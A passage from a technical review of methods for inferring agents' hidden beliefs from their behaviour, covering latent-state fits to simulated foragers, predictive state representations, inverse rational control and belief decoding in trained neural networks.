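The three factors convert the latent state into the agent's states, apply the agent's own transition rules, and convert the result back. In the two-by-two example, a press makes the belief low whatever it was before, and a low belief occurs with state A in 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%, of cases. The fitted matrix for a press should therefore give a probability of about 0.89 of ending in A from either state. If the probability from B were only 0.5, the latent states would still occur with the right beliefs, but the transitions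 between the states would be wrong.

A simulation also lets researchers change the agent's belief directly. They could raise it to 0.9 in the middle of a wait, put the fitted model in the corresponding latent state, and compare what the agent and the model do next. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* proposes a similar test for models of real people, using an event with a known announcement time, such as a disruption, instead of a direct intervention. In the paper's simulations, predicting the full change in behavior was harder than shifting the model's predictions locally.

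### Why there were fewer states than beliefs

Held-out likelihood was highest when the model had fewer latent states than the agent's belief grid had cells. Kumar and Pitkow interpret this as compression, which is expected because an observer cannot distinguish beliefs that lead to the same future behavior.

Suppose a forager presses at the 10-second box when its belief reaches 0.7, and its beliefs are divided into ten equal bins. If it returns from the other box with a belief of 0.75 or 0.95, it presses immediately, and the press resets the belief to zero. The top three bins can therefore share one latent state, which leaves eight states. Beliefs of 0.3 and 0.5 can't share a state, because the forager waits 8.5 seconds before pressing from 0.3 and 5.1 seconds from 0.5.

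The general principle comes from work on predictive state representations, which describe the state of a system entirely by predictions about its future. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) defines a "test" as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations if someone carries out its actions. The predictions for a set of tests fully describe the state if they determine the prediction for every other test.

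Their example has five positions in a row. A "float" moves the system one position left or right at random. A "reset" sends it to the right-hand end, and produces a 1 if it was already there and a 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 from a reset is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. A POMDP for this system keeps a belief over the five positions. Two predictions can replace that belief, the chance of a 1 from a reset now and the chance of a 1 from a reset after one more float, because together they show how far along the sequence the system is.

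Updating those two predictions requires a nonlinear rule. If every prediction has to be a weighted sum of the chosen ones, the example needs five tests. Littman and colleagues prove that this linear version never needs more tests than there are states in the smallest POMDP of the system. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) shows that no HMM or POMDP with fewer states than the system's linear dimension can reproduce the system exactly. The linear dimension is the number of linearly independent rows in a table with a row for every possible history, a column for every test, and the predictions as entries.

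To an observer, the forager is a system that takes in outcomes and produces actions. A test of this system could be whether the forager will press within the next six seconds if nothing else happens, which it will do if its belief is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3. The number of latent states the observer needs depends on how many such differences there are in the forager's behavior, and the size of the forager's belief grid matters only if it changes those differences. *Bridging State and History Representations*, a 2024 review of related methods, connects these groups of equivalent histories to the "causal states" of computational mechanics, which are the smallest summaries of the past that keep all of its information about the future.

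*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) shows how much such merging can reduce the number of possibilities. In its simulation, a school bully tries to predict how a teacher will punish him. He considers 66 possible teachers, who differ in how much they care about each of three students. Merging the teachers who would behave identically left 58 of the 66 types of bully with five teachers to consider, and the other eight with four. These teachers differ in their preferences, not their beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs.

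### Merging because the data run out

Exact equivalence probably doesn't fully explain the smaller number of states. Kumar and Pitkow's model has to predict rewards as well as actions, and a press at a belief of 0.85 succeeds slightly more often than a press at 0.80. This separates the two beliefs in principle, but knowing which one applies improves the prediction of a press's outcome by only about 0.002 units of log-likelihood. Adding a tenth state to a model with three actions carries a penalty of about 27 units, so justifying the split would take more than 12,000 presses, or over 40 hours of foraging at one press every 12 seconds.

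It is easy to check in a simulation whether beliefs merged for this reason. If ten times as much data gives the same number of states, the merged beliefs are probably equivalent in practice.

A model may combine two beliefs that lead to the same behavior in one task but to different behavior in another. If the penalty for a press rose from 0.3 to 0.8, a press at a belief of 0.75 would lose 0.05 on average and a press at 0.95 would gain 0.15. An observer whose model had combined these beliefs could not predict which forager would stop pressing. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the general problem. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on how well anyone can predict its behavior in a new environment from its past behavior alone.

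An advantage of predictions over numbered states is that they keep their meaning from one fit to the next. The chance of a press within six seconds is the same quantity in every model, whereas state 4 may represent something different in each. Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017), in *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations*, add that models based on predictions can be learned without the problem of local maxima that affects EM. However, the standard learning methods have often performed poorly in practice, and they sometimes produce negative probabilities.

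### What location explains

In Kumar and Pitkow's table, the agent's recorded state includes its location and rewards as well as its beliefs. An observer can see the location and rewards without a model, so such a table could show clear blocks even if the latent states were unrelated to beliefs.

The two-by-two table could arise in this way. Suppose state A means only "at the 10-second box" and state B means "somewhere else". A forager at the box keeps pressing, which keeps its belief about that box low most of the time, and the belief rises while the forager is away. The entries could be exactly 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.45, and the latent state would carry 0.40 bits about the belief, but an observer who already knew the forager's location would learn nothing more about the belief from the state.

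A stronger check would measure the information that remains once the observer knows the obvious facts:

I(s; b | k) = H(b | k) − H(b | k, s)

Here k stands for the location, the last outcome and the time since the last press at each box. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a practical version for language models. They train one simple predictor on the known facts alone and another on the known facts plus the representation under study, then compare the two on new data. For the forager, both predictors would predict the recorded belief, but only the second would receive the latent-state probabilities. These should come from filtering, so that they contain no information from later presses.

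The second predictor should receive the known facts too. If the latent states captured only the part of the belief that location and timing miss, they might predict the belief less well than elapsed time alone, and a direct comparison would make them look useless. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model ELMo. Its second layer seemed to hold 0.04 bits less information than its first about whether a word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. When the predictors for both layers also received the word's identity, the gap was 0.02 bits.

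### A stopwatch as the rival

Time since the last press is a hard baseline to beat in this task, because each press resets the belief about that box to zero, after which it rises along a fixed curve. In *Inverse POMDP* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), where food appears with probability 0.1 at each step and vanishes with probability 0.01, the belief rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and onwards towards 0.91. The time since each box was last pressed is therefore enough to work out both beliefs exactly, except for the effects of diffusion.

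This changes what the optimal-agent experiment can show. In the task Kumar and Pitkow describe, which has no coloured cue, no fitted model could do much better than two stopwatches, and one with fewer states than the belief grid would probably do worse. A successful fit would show, from behavior alone, that these two intervals matter and that a press resets them. This is still useful, since nobody knows in advance which intervals a real animal tracks. But fitting a model to an agent that timed its presses and had no beliefs about food would give the same result.

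Because the agent's beliefs diffuse, the latent states can add a little information about them beyond what elapsed time provides. If diffusion has moved the agent's belief about a box up by one bin, the agent will tend to leave for that box early, and the early departure is evidence of the change. The conditional information between the fitted states and the recorded beliefs, given elapsed time, would show whether the states capture this.

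The version of the task with coloured cues would be a better test. Wu and colleagues used five colours, from blue to red, drawn from binomial distributions with parameters 0.4 and 0.6. The natural reading of these parameters is that the reddest colour is about five times as likely when the box is full as when it is empty. Seeing it once would then move a belief of 0.5 to 0.84, and seeing the bluest colour would move it to 0.16. Two foragers could therefore hold very different beliefs after the same elapsed time, and a model that told them apart would have recovered more than elapsed time. The baseline should then also include the most recent colour, to test whether the states combine evidence over several looks.

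### Shuffled baselines

In a finite record, latent states seem to carry some information about beliefs even when the two are unrelated. With 10 latent states, 100 beliefs and 5,000 independent time steps, a standard approximation gives 0.13 bits of spurious information. Real time steps are not independent, which makes the problem worse. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* explains that when peaks in two slowly changing signals coincide by chance, the points around them coincide too.

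Shuffling individual time steps would destroy this slow change and give a baseline that is too easy to beat. The usual alternative is to shift one series relative to the other, moving the values that run past the end back to the start. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* uses every possible shift of its behavioral labels. For a forager with regular habits, though, some shifts would barely disrupt the match. If it presses every 12 seconds, a shift of 12 or 24 seconds lines its beliefs up with almost the same latent states.

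Comparing separate sessions avoids this difficulty if the sessions don't have the same rhythm. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* applies this to neurons thought to represent the value of an action. Such a neuron's activity should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from other days. In the paper's examples, slow changes in the signals pushed the true threshold for significance well above the conventional one. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* cuts all sessions to the same length, then uses 1,000 random pairings of them.

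Simulated foragers suit this method because a researcher can generate as many runs as needed. The researcher would score the latent states from one run against the beliefs recorded in that run and in 99 others. If the states track the agent's beliefs, the score for the matching run should stand out from the rest, even when the predictors also have the location, the last outcome and both stopwatches as inputs.

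## Simulated agents: models that assume the agent reasons

Kumar and Pitkow fitted numbered states to their simulated forager, then needed a translation table to match those states to beliefs. An observer can avoid that step by assuming that the agent reasons, meaning that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that serve its goals. Each latent state is then a belief by construction. The observer must then find the assumptions and goals that would lead such an agent to behave as this one did.

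### Inverse rational control

Wu and colleagues call their version of this approach inverse rational control (IRC). Their agent is rational only in the sense that it does as well as it can given its assumptions about how the boxes work, which may be wrong. The observer puts the agent's assumptions and costs into a list of parameters, θ, and derives the whole hidden-state model from it.

The assumed rates fix the transitions. For each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the next belief, and sorting the beliefs into bins turns the rule into a matrix. To get the action probabilities, the observer solves the agent's planning problem. The solution is a value Q(b, a), the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a at belief b. A softmax rule converts these values into probabilities:

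π(a | b) = exp(Q(b, a)/τ) ÷ [sum over all actions a′ of exp(Q(b, a′)/τ)]

The temperature τ determines how often the agent takes a worse action. With τ = 0.2, the value in the paper's simulation, an agent with two options takes the better one 62% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more, and 88% of the time if it is worth 0.4 more. Without this allowance for mistakes, one suboptimal press would give the whole record zero probability under the model.

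EM then searches for θ. The expectation step uses the same forward and backward recursions as before to work out which beliefs the agent probably held. The maximization step is different, because the observer can't adjust the entries of a matrix one at a time. Raising the assumed rate at which food appears changes every transition out of a waiting state and, through planning, the action probabilities as well. The observer therefore moves θ in small steps that increase the expected value of

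sum over t of [log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ; θ)]

The assumed rates affect both terms, while the costs affect only the first. The true rates φ appear in neither, so neither term pulls the assumed rates towards them.

For the two-box task with coloured cues, θ has about ten entries, whereas a ten-state action-dependent model has 270 free transition probabilities. The entries of θ are the rates at which food appears and disappears at each box, two parameters for the colours, the penalties for pressing and travelling, a small reward for resting between the boxes, and the temperature.

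### A forager with mistaken assumptions

Wu and colleagues tested IRC on a simulated forager that was wrong about every rate in the task.

| | True value | Forager's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears at box 1 (per step) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears at box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears at box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears at box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Colour parameters | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

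If we ignore the colours, these mistakes make the forager too optimistic soon after a press and too pessimistic later. Three steps after a press at box 1, it believes food is present with probability 0.44, when the true probability is 0.37. If it keeps waiting, its belief levels off at 0.67 and the true probability at 0.75. The forager's press cost was 0.3.

EM recovered parameters close to the forager's own from 5,000 time points of actions, colours, locations and rewards. Wu and colleagues expect the remaining errors to shrink with more data. The inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the recorded ones, although the paper shows this in a plot and gives no coefficient. They also built a second forager from the fitted parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time at each location, and left similar intervals between presses and between trips.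 This similarity in behaviour is weaker evidence than the match in beliefs, because two foragers can behave alike for different reasons.

The researchers hoped that recovered beliefs would help interpret neural activity, and *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) pursued this with a trained network.

### When the agent's observations are private

In the two-box simulation, the experimenter sees every colour the forager sees. In other tasks, much of the uncertainty comes from noise in the agent's own senses, which nobody else can record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends IRC to one such task, "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground of a virtual landscape, and the agent has to steer to the spot and stop there. The ground's texture gives the agent a sense of its speed but no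 landmarks, so it has to track its position by adding up noisy estimates of its own movement.

The experimenter knows exactly where the agent is, but not where the agent thinks it is. Even an observer who knew all the agent's assumptions couldn't calculate its belief.

Kwon and colleagues fill in the missing observations by simulation. For the current guess at θ, they draw 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have received. They run each sequence through an extended Kalman filter, which maintains a best estimate of the position and a measure of its uncertainty. They then adjust θ to increase the average, over the 50 sequences, of

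sum over t of [log O(oₜ | zₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

The first term is high when the imagined observations are plausible given the agent's true position, and the second is high when the resulting beliefs explain its actions.

Planning is also harder here because positions, speeds and beliefs all vary continuously. Solving the planning problem again for every new θ would be very slow, so the researchers trained two neural networks in advance on a range of possible agents, with θ as an additional input. Changing θ then gives the policy of a different agent.

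The method closely recovered the test agent's parameters from 500 simulated trials of 5 to 15 steps each. That much data is practical to collect, since participants in this task complete hundreds of trials. Kwon and colleagues could not compare the method with another because none existed for tasks with continuous states and actions.

### Agents that guess and agents that forget

IRC's agents keep track of probabilities. A real agent might use a simpler method, holding one hypothesis at a time and occasionally changing it. Such a hypothesis is a belief only in a loose sense, since it isn't a probability distribution. *Inverse stochastic learning* (Tomov, 2024) adapts IRC to such agents. Its simulated subject chose between left and right, and the rewarded side changed from one block of trials to the next. After a reward, the subject kept its hypothesis about which side was rewarded, but after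 a trial without a reward, it switched with some probability.

An observer who knows this rule still can't tell when the subject has switched. Tomov uses a particle filter, which runs many simulated copies of the subject and discards those that don't fit the subject's choices. Suppose 100 copies all favour left and then see an unrewarded trial, after which each switches with probability 0.5. About 50 now favour each side. If subjects choose the side they favour 90% of the time and the subject then chooses left, the observer's probability that it still favours left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If that choice earns a reward and the subject chooses left again, smoothing raises the estimate for the earlier trial to 0.99.

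Tomov compared three estimates with the subject's recorded hypothesis:

| Estimate | Correlation with the subject's hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Average of simulated learners, ignoring the subject's choices | 0.53 |
| Filtering (choices so far) | 0.66 |
| Smoothing (all choices) | 0.73 |

The average of the simulated learners correlated at 0.97 with the side that was actually rewarded. An experimenter who used this average to estimate the subject's hypothesis would have tracked the task more than the subject. Even smoothing accounted for only about half of the variation (0.73² = 0.53), although the model included the subject's own learning rule. When learning is partly random and each choice reveals little, some uncertainty remains however good the model is.

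Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated a forgetful agent in a T-shaped maze. An object in a side room shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, each of the agent's memories of seeing the object is erased with probability θ. The agent works out its belief from the memories it still has and accounts for its forgetting when it plans.

An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it lingers to collect more sightings, which helps because a single sighting has a 13% chance of surviving four steps, while the chance that at least one of three survives that long is 34%. At θ = 0.7, the agent sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it doesn't look and picks an arm at random. The returns to the side room would look irrational to an observer who assumed perfect memory.

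When a memory disappears, the belief changes as if the agent had never made that observation. The next belief depends on everything the agent still remembers, not just on its present belief, so a transition matrix between beliefs can't describe how the belief changes. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, in which the outer level holds candidate values of θ and the inner level holds many possible memories for each candidate. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the candidates whose simulated agents would probably have done the same.

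The average error in θ, the forgetting rate, fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze. In one example with a true value of 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 fit the evidence for a while before the estimate settled on 0.4. These figures don't measure how accurately the method inferred the beliefs themselves. A simulated AI assistant that used the method learned to leave agents with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and give the most forgetful ones direct advice.

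### Neural networks trained on simulated agents

Each of these methods required its own inference procedure. Pan and colleagues replace such procedures with LaseNet, a neural network trained on simulated participants. It can be used with any model that can be simulated, even one whose likelihood cannot be calculated.

In one of their tasks, a simulated participant sees three coloured arrows, each pointing left or right, and learns which colour to follow. The observer sees only whether the participant chose left or right. At least two of the arrows always point the same way, so the choice often leaves the colour in doubt. LaseNet identified the colour the participant was following 92.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a particle filter, even with the true parameters. The network's use of later trials probably explains part of the difference, as with Tomov's smoothing.

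In a harder task, the participant held one of 24 possible sets of rules about which response went with which stimulus. LaseNet identified the right set 54.7% of the time and a particle method 45%, compared with 4% by guessing. The two approaches were almost equal, at 84.3% and 83.2%, with a three-state model of attention, for which EM already works well.

A network's reliability depends on the simulated participants used to train it. In one test, Pan and colleagues trained one network on participants with a narrow range of behavior and another on participants spread evenly over a wider range. The second was more reliable on new participants of several kinds. When a real participant is unlike any in the training data, a network still produces an answer in the same form, without a warning.

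Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, train a neural network to predict what a Bayesian agent would do for any combination of prior, perceptual noise and costs. A standard statistical method then infers those quantities from behavior. Training takes ten minutes, and analyzing 60 trials takes about ten seconds. The method gives the full range of plausible parameter values rather than only the best one, which makes it much easier to see when quite different explanations fit equally well.

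### One wait, several explanations

Wait times alone can't distinguish a forager's assumptions from its policy. A 12-second wait fits both a forager that assumes a 10-second delay and presses when its belief reaches 0.70, and one that assumes a 20-second delay and presses when its belief reaches 0.45.

IRC doesn't let the observer choose the threshold freely, since it has to follow from planning, but the press cost can still make up the difference. Suppose that the forager stays at one box and chooses the wait w that maximizes its average gain per second. If it assumes a mean delay of m and values food at 1 and a press at −k, that gain is

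[1 − exp(−w/m) − k] ÷ w

Setting the slope to zero shows which press cost makes w the best wait:

k = 1 − (1 + w/m) exp(−w/m)

For a 12-second wait, the possibilities include these:

| Assumed mean delay | Belief at the press | Press cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 10 seconds | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 20 seconds | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 30 seconds | 0.33 | 0.06 |

All four foragers are perfectly rational given their own assumptions, and all wait 12 seconds. An analyst who chooses the wrong row will infer the wrong belief throughout the wait. Six seconds after a press, the belief is 0.45 in the second row and 0.26 in the third. Variation in the waits adds some evidence about which row is right, but the temperature is also unknown and can account for some of that variation.

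The same trade-off appears in Wu and colleagues' fit. They describe a mismatch in which food is expected to appear at higher rates and disappear at lower ones, and a higher press cost compensates by making presses less frequent. They attribute these expectations to the agent, but the agent's listed assumptions include higher rates of disappearance, so the description probably applies to the fitted model. If so, the fit moved in the direction the table predicts, toward food that seems easier to find and a higher press cost.

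The outcomes of the presses contain evidence that IRC doesn't use. If the true delay is 10 seconds, a forager in the third row expects food from 9 presses in 20 and gets it from 14. An animal that learned from experience would eventually revise its assumption, but IRC treats θ as fixed, so this mismatch doesn't affect the fit. An observer could add a rule that experienced animals have roughly correct assumptions. But Török and colleagues' participants took days to learn the structure of their task, and such a rule would hide the kind of error that IRC is supposed to find.

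### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much worse if the observer doesn't assume rationality. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer is allowed to know the policy perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't help. Even then, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner connects the two. The forager that presses every 12 seconds might be one of the following:

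- a competent planner that wants food and dislikes effort;
- a planner that presses every 12 seconds whatever it wants, and happens to want nothing;
- a planner that looks only one step ahead and finds it rewarding to press at 12 seconds;
- a planner that hates food, enjoys effort and always does the opposite of what would serve it best.

Choosing the simplest description does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the second and third descriptions are close to the simplest possible, because they need little more than a copy of the policy. The fourth reverses the sign of the reward and of the planner in the first, which adds almost nothing to the program. The first description also has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how serious they are.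 Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this takes additional information.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behavior, which can't come from the behavior itself. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

IRC makes this kind of assumption by fixing the planner. It assumes that the agent follows Bayes' rule and plans well, apart from softmax noise, which excludes the second and fourth foragers. The reward function in IRC contains only a few specified costs and benefits, which excludes the third. The trade-off between assumed rates and costs remains. This is a narrower problem, and experiments can reduce it, but the recovered beliefs are only as credible as the assumption that the agent plans this way.

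### Experiments that separate beliefs from costs

One option is to change the costs by a known amount. The foragers in the second and third rows of the table have assumed delays of 10 and 20 seconds. If each press also costs the forager a fifth of a food reward, the first one's best wait rises from 12 seconds to 18, and the second one's rises to 23. If waits vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a handful of waits would be enough to tell the two foragers apart.

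Doubling the amount of food works less well. It also makes both foragers press sooner, but their waits become 7.4 and 8.0 seconds, a difference that would take about 100 waits to detect. Simulating the candidate agents before the experiment would show which changes are worth making.

Another option is to vary the quality of the evidence. Straub and colleagues studied tasks in which people aim for a target and tend to fall short. A person might fall short because they expect targets to be close or because they especially want to avoid overshooting. In 100 simulated data sets, estimates of the prior and the cost were less accurate when both were unknown than when one was fixed at its true value.

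They then simulated people aiming at targets that were sometimes clear and sometimes blurred. In their model, the weight of the prior in the person's estimate (on a logarithmic scale) is

σ² ÷ (σ² + σ₀²)

where σ is the perceptual noise and σ₀ is the width of the prior. With a prior width of 0.2, the prior has a weight of 20% for clear targets (σ = 0.1) and 50% for blurred ones (σ = 0.2). The cost of effort stays the same, so only the effect of the prior changes with the blur. With 45 trials of each kind, the method recovered both the prior and the cost with good precision. With 90 trials at a single noise level, it left more uncertainty about both. For the forager, the coloured cues could serve the same purpose if the experimenter made them more informative in some sessions than in others.

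The ambiguity also appears in real data. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from a person trying to produce a given force, and the choice of cost function greatly changed the inferred prior. For a person sliding a virtual puck, they couldn't determine from the data which cost function was best.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) report that a related method can separate the two influences even when actions also gather information (*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*). This matters for foraging, where a press both collects food and reveals whether the box was empty.

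Observing someone on several tasks can also help. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer what people think their actions will do. If someone pursues only one goal, an observer can explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to lead straight to that goal. This explanation fails once the same person, starting from the same place, takes different actions to reach different goals. In simulations on a grid, inferences about these expectations became more accurate as the number of tasks increased.

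Reddy and colleagues also restrict the family of internal models. In one version, an agent may be wrong about which action leads where, but it can't expect to reach a square that no action could reach. This restriction helped when the agent's assumptions were fairly close to reality.

These remedies don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that observing an agent in many tasks need not resolve the ambiguity. Reddy and colleagues assume that the agent plans nearly optimally and that the observer knows the rewards in the training tasks. Knowing the rewards turned out to be important. A method that estimated the rewards and the agent's assumptions together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. In the two-box task, an experimenter could measure the press cost separately by making the boxes transparent and seeing how much effort the forager will make for a reward it can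 see. Beliefs about hidden food would then play no part.

Reddy and colleagues then tried their method on 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers built software that worked out where each player expected an action to lead, then chose an action that would actually lead there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. This supports the inferred assumptions, even though there was no record of what the players believed. However, the software also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed.

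### Labelled and unlabelled states compared

Unlike a numbered state, an IRC state such as "belief of 0.6 that box 1 is full" means the same thing for every animal and every fit. IRC can also show why a belief is wrong, such as when the animal expects food to disappear too quickly. It can predict what the animal would do if the costs changed, whereas the transition matrices of an unlabelled model describe behaviour only under the recorded conditions.

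IRC also usually needs less data, since every time step provides evidence about the same ten or so parameters. But it takes more computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for each candidate θ or train a network to do so in advance.

Both advantages depend on the agent reasoning as the model assumes. If an animal pressed every 12 seconds out of habit, with no expectations about food, IRC would still assign it a belief that rose smoothly to 0.70 or 0.45 before each press. An unlabelled model would at least leave open what its waiting states mean.

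Some errors are less serious. Suppose a forager correctly assumes a mean delay of 10 seconds but has an internal clock that runs at half speed. Its belief after t seconds is the same as that of a forager with an accurate clock and an assumed delay of 20 seconds. IRC would wrongly infer that the forager had mistaken the delay, but could still infer its moment-to-moment beliefs correctly.

Tomov similarly writes that models driven by data can fit noise and be hard to interpret, while models driven by theory tend to treat every departure from the ideal as noise. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* takes an intermediate approach for tasks such as following a moving target. In its model, the agent uses new evidence to correct an internal estimate of the target's position and acts on that estimate. Fitting the model determines how strongly the evidence corrects the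 estimate and how strongly the action responds to it, without assuming that either is optimal or specifying a cost function.

On simulated agents, the method recovered the true parameters with less than 5% error. When the researchers fitted it to human data, they found that people responded less strongly to their own estimates when the target was harder to see. In the standard optimal model, the strength of this response doesn't depend on uncertainty, so a method that assumed the standard model would have missed the change. The researchers think noise in people's computations explains the weaker response.

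An observer can also fit both kinds of model and compare their held-out likelihoods. If an unlabelled model predicts new sessions clearly better than IRC does, the agent is doing something that the theory leaves out. If IRC predicts as well with far fewer parameters, that is some evidence for the assumption that the agent reasons, because IRC could have predicted worse.

### Testing a model on its own kind of agent

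In most of the successful recoveries in this section, the researchers defined a family of agents, generated data from one member, and fitted the same family to the data. Wu and colleagues' forager followed Bayes' rule and a softmax policy, just as their fitted model did. Kwon and colleagues' test agent came from the family they had used to train their networks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the true forgetting rate was always one of the 11 values the observer considered, and the observer had correct models of the maze and of how the agent forgot.

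Such tests are still necessary because they show whether the record contains enough information to find the answer when the model is right. One such test revealed the trade-off between priors and costs. But they are circular as evidence that the method would recover an animal's beliefs, because they can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

In the T-maze, for example, an agent that keeps going back to the side room may have forgotten what it saw, or it may remember perfectly but believe that the object, and with it the rewarded arm, sometimes changes. Zhu and colleagues' method assumes that the agent knows the object stays the same. It would therefore attribute the return visits of an agent with that belief to forgetting, and could produce a precise estimate of the forgetting rate even though the true rate is zero.

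To avoid circularity, the test agents must come from outside the fitted model family. Pan and colleagues came closer to this by using a model with the wrong number of attention states, and accuracy fell significantly. Kumar and Pitkow's experiment was also less circular than those on IRC, because their fitted model contained neither Bayes' rule nor planning.

A revealing test agent for IRC would be a forager that presses at times set by a clock and has no beliefs about food. Raising the penalty for each press would distinguish it from a reasoning forager with the same waits, because only the reasoning forager would start to wait longer.

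## Trained networks, whose activity can be read

The designers of a neural network that learns a task choose its size, connections and training signal, but they don't have to write Bayes' rule into it or set aside a variable for its belief. Recovering beliefs from such a network is therefore a less circular test of the inference method than recovering them from an agent built to match the fitted model. Researchers can also read the activity of every unit at every step, which they can't do with an animal.

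However, there is no recorded belief to check against. The activity is a long list of numbers, and a researcher has to work out which combination of them, if any, represents a belief. The usual method is linear decoding:

b̂ₜ = Wzₜ + c

Here zₜ is the activity at step t. Regression finds the W and c that bring the decoded belief b̂ₜ as close as possible to a target belief, which must be obtained separately. The target can be the belief of an ideal observer who knows the true rules of the task, or the belief that a method such as IRC infers from the network's behavior. The choice matters when the network has learned something false about the task, because an ideal observer would not share its mistake.

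### A network that learned to forage

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* uses beliefs inferred from behavior. The researchers trained a network on the two-box task with coloured cues, which Pitkow describes as a generalization of a widely used foraging task. According to HealthExec, the network had to combine evidence as it arrived, remember past events and plan its next moves.

The researchers' published code, XaqLab's *IRC_TwoSiteForaging*, shows how the network learned. A program first generated the behavior of many POMDP agents, or "teachers", that solved versions of the task with different parameters. The network learned to imitate them, then performed a new version of the task in which its own actions determined what happened next.

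They fitted IRC to this behavior, which gave them an internal model, a set of costs and a belief for every step. They then looked for the inferred beliefs in the network's activity. This requires an assumption about how activity represents a belief, which Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The activity might represent the probability itself, its logarithm, or a series of samples. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.10 is the same size as one from 0.50 to 0.59, but on a logarithmic scale it is 14 times as large. A linear readout of probability could therefore miss a belief that the network represents logarithmically.

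The paper's framework divides the analysis into three parts:

- **Encoding** is how the activity represents the current belief.
- **Recoding** is how the represented belief changes from one step to the next.
- **Decoding** is how the represented belief leads to an action. (Most other studies use this word for a researcher's reading of the activity.)

The researchers report that IRC recovered the agent's internal model and preferences, and that the network's computations were consistent with them. They also recovered Markovian dynamics within the "neural manifold", the set of activity patterns that represents the task. Markovian here means that the next represented belief depends only on the present one, the action and the new observation.

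Some circularity remains, because the teachers solved the same kind of belief MDP that IRC fits. A network that imitates them well will behave much like the agents IRC models, so IRC's success in explaining its behavior is not very surprising. The network's activity is more informative, because training rewarded it only for choosing the teachers' actions. It could have produced those actions in other ways, such as by responding to elapsed time and the last few colours without combining them into a probability.

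### Why the dynamics matter

Pitkow explains the test of dynamics in Rice University's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* (2020). The beliefs in the behavioral model and the activity that represents them both change over time. If the two change in parallel, researchers can be more confident that they have captured the computation behind the beliefs.

An accurate readout is not enough, as the mistaken forager from the original IRC simulation illustrates. If we ignore the colours, one step of waiting at box 1 changes its belief according to the first of these rules, while the true rates give the second:

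Forager: b′ = 0.20 + 0.70b

Ideal observer: b′ = 0.15 + 0.80b

The forager's belief and the ideal observer's both start from zero after a press, and they correlate at 0.99 over the next ten steps. Because regression can rescale and shift the activity, activity that carried only the ideal observer's belief would also give an excellent fit to the forager's.

The dynamics are easier to tell apart. The forager's belief closes 30% of the remaining distance to its final level at each step, and the ideal observer's closes 20%. Stretching or shifting a curve doesn't change these percentages. (A large network may contain signals with many different time courses, and regression could mix them to imitate either curve, so the comparison is not foolproof.)

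If the readout is accurate, the decoded beliefs will partly follow the update rule automatically, because the readout's training targets follow it. The readout's errors offer a more independent check. Suppose IRC infers a belief of 0.40 at some step, but the readout gives 0.50. If the network holds the higher belief, the difference of 0.10 should shrink to 0.07 after another step of waiting, and to zero after a press. If the difference is random noise in the readout, it should disappear in both cases. If it comes from a slow signal unrelated to food, it should remain after the press.

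### Networks trained only to predict reward

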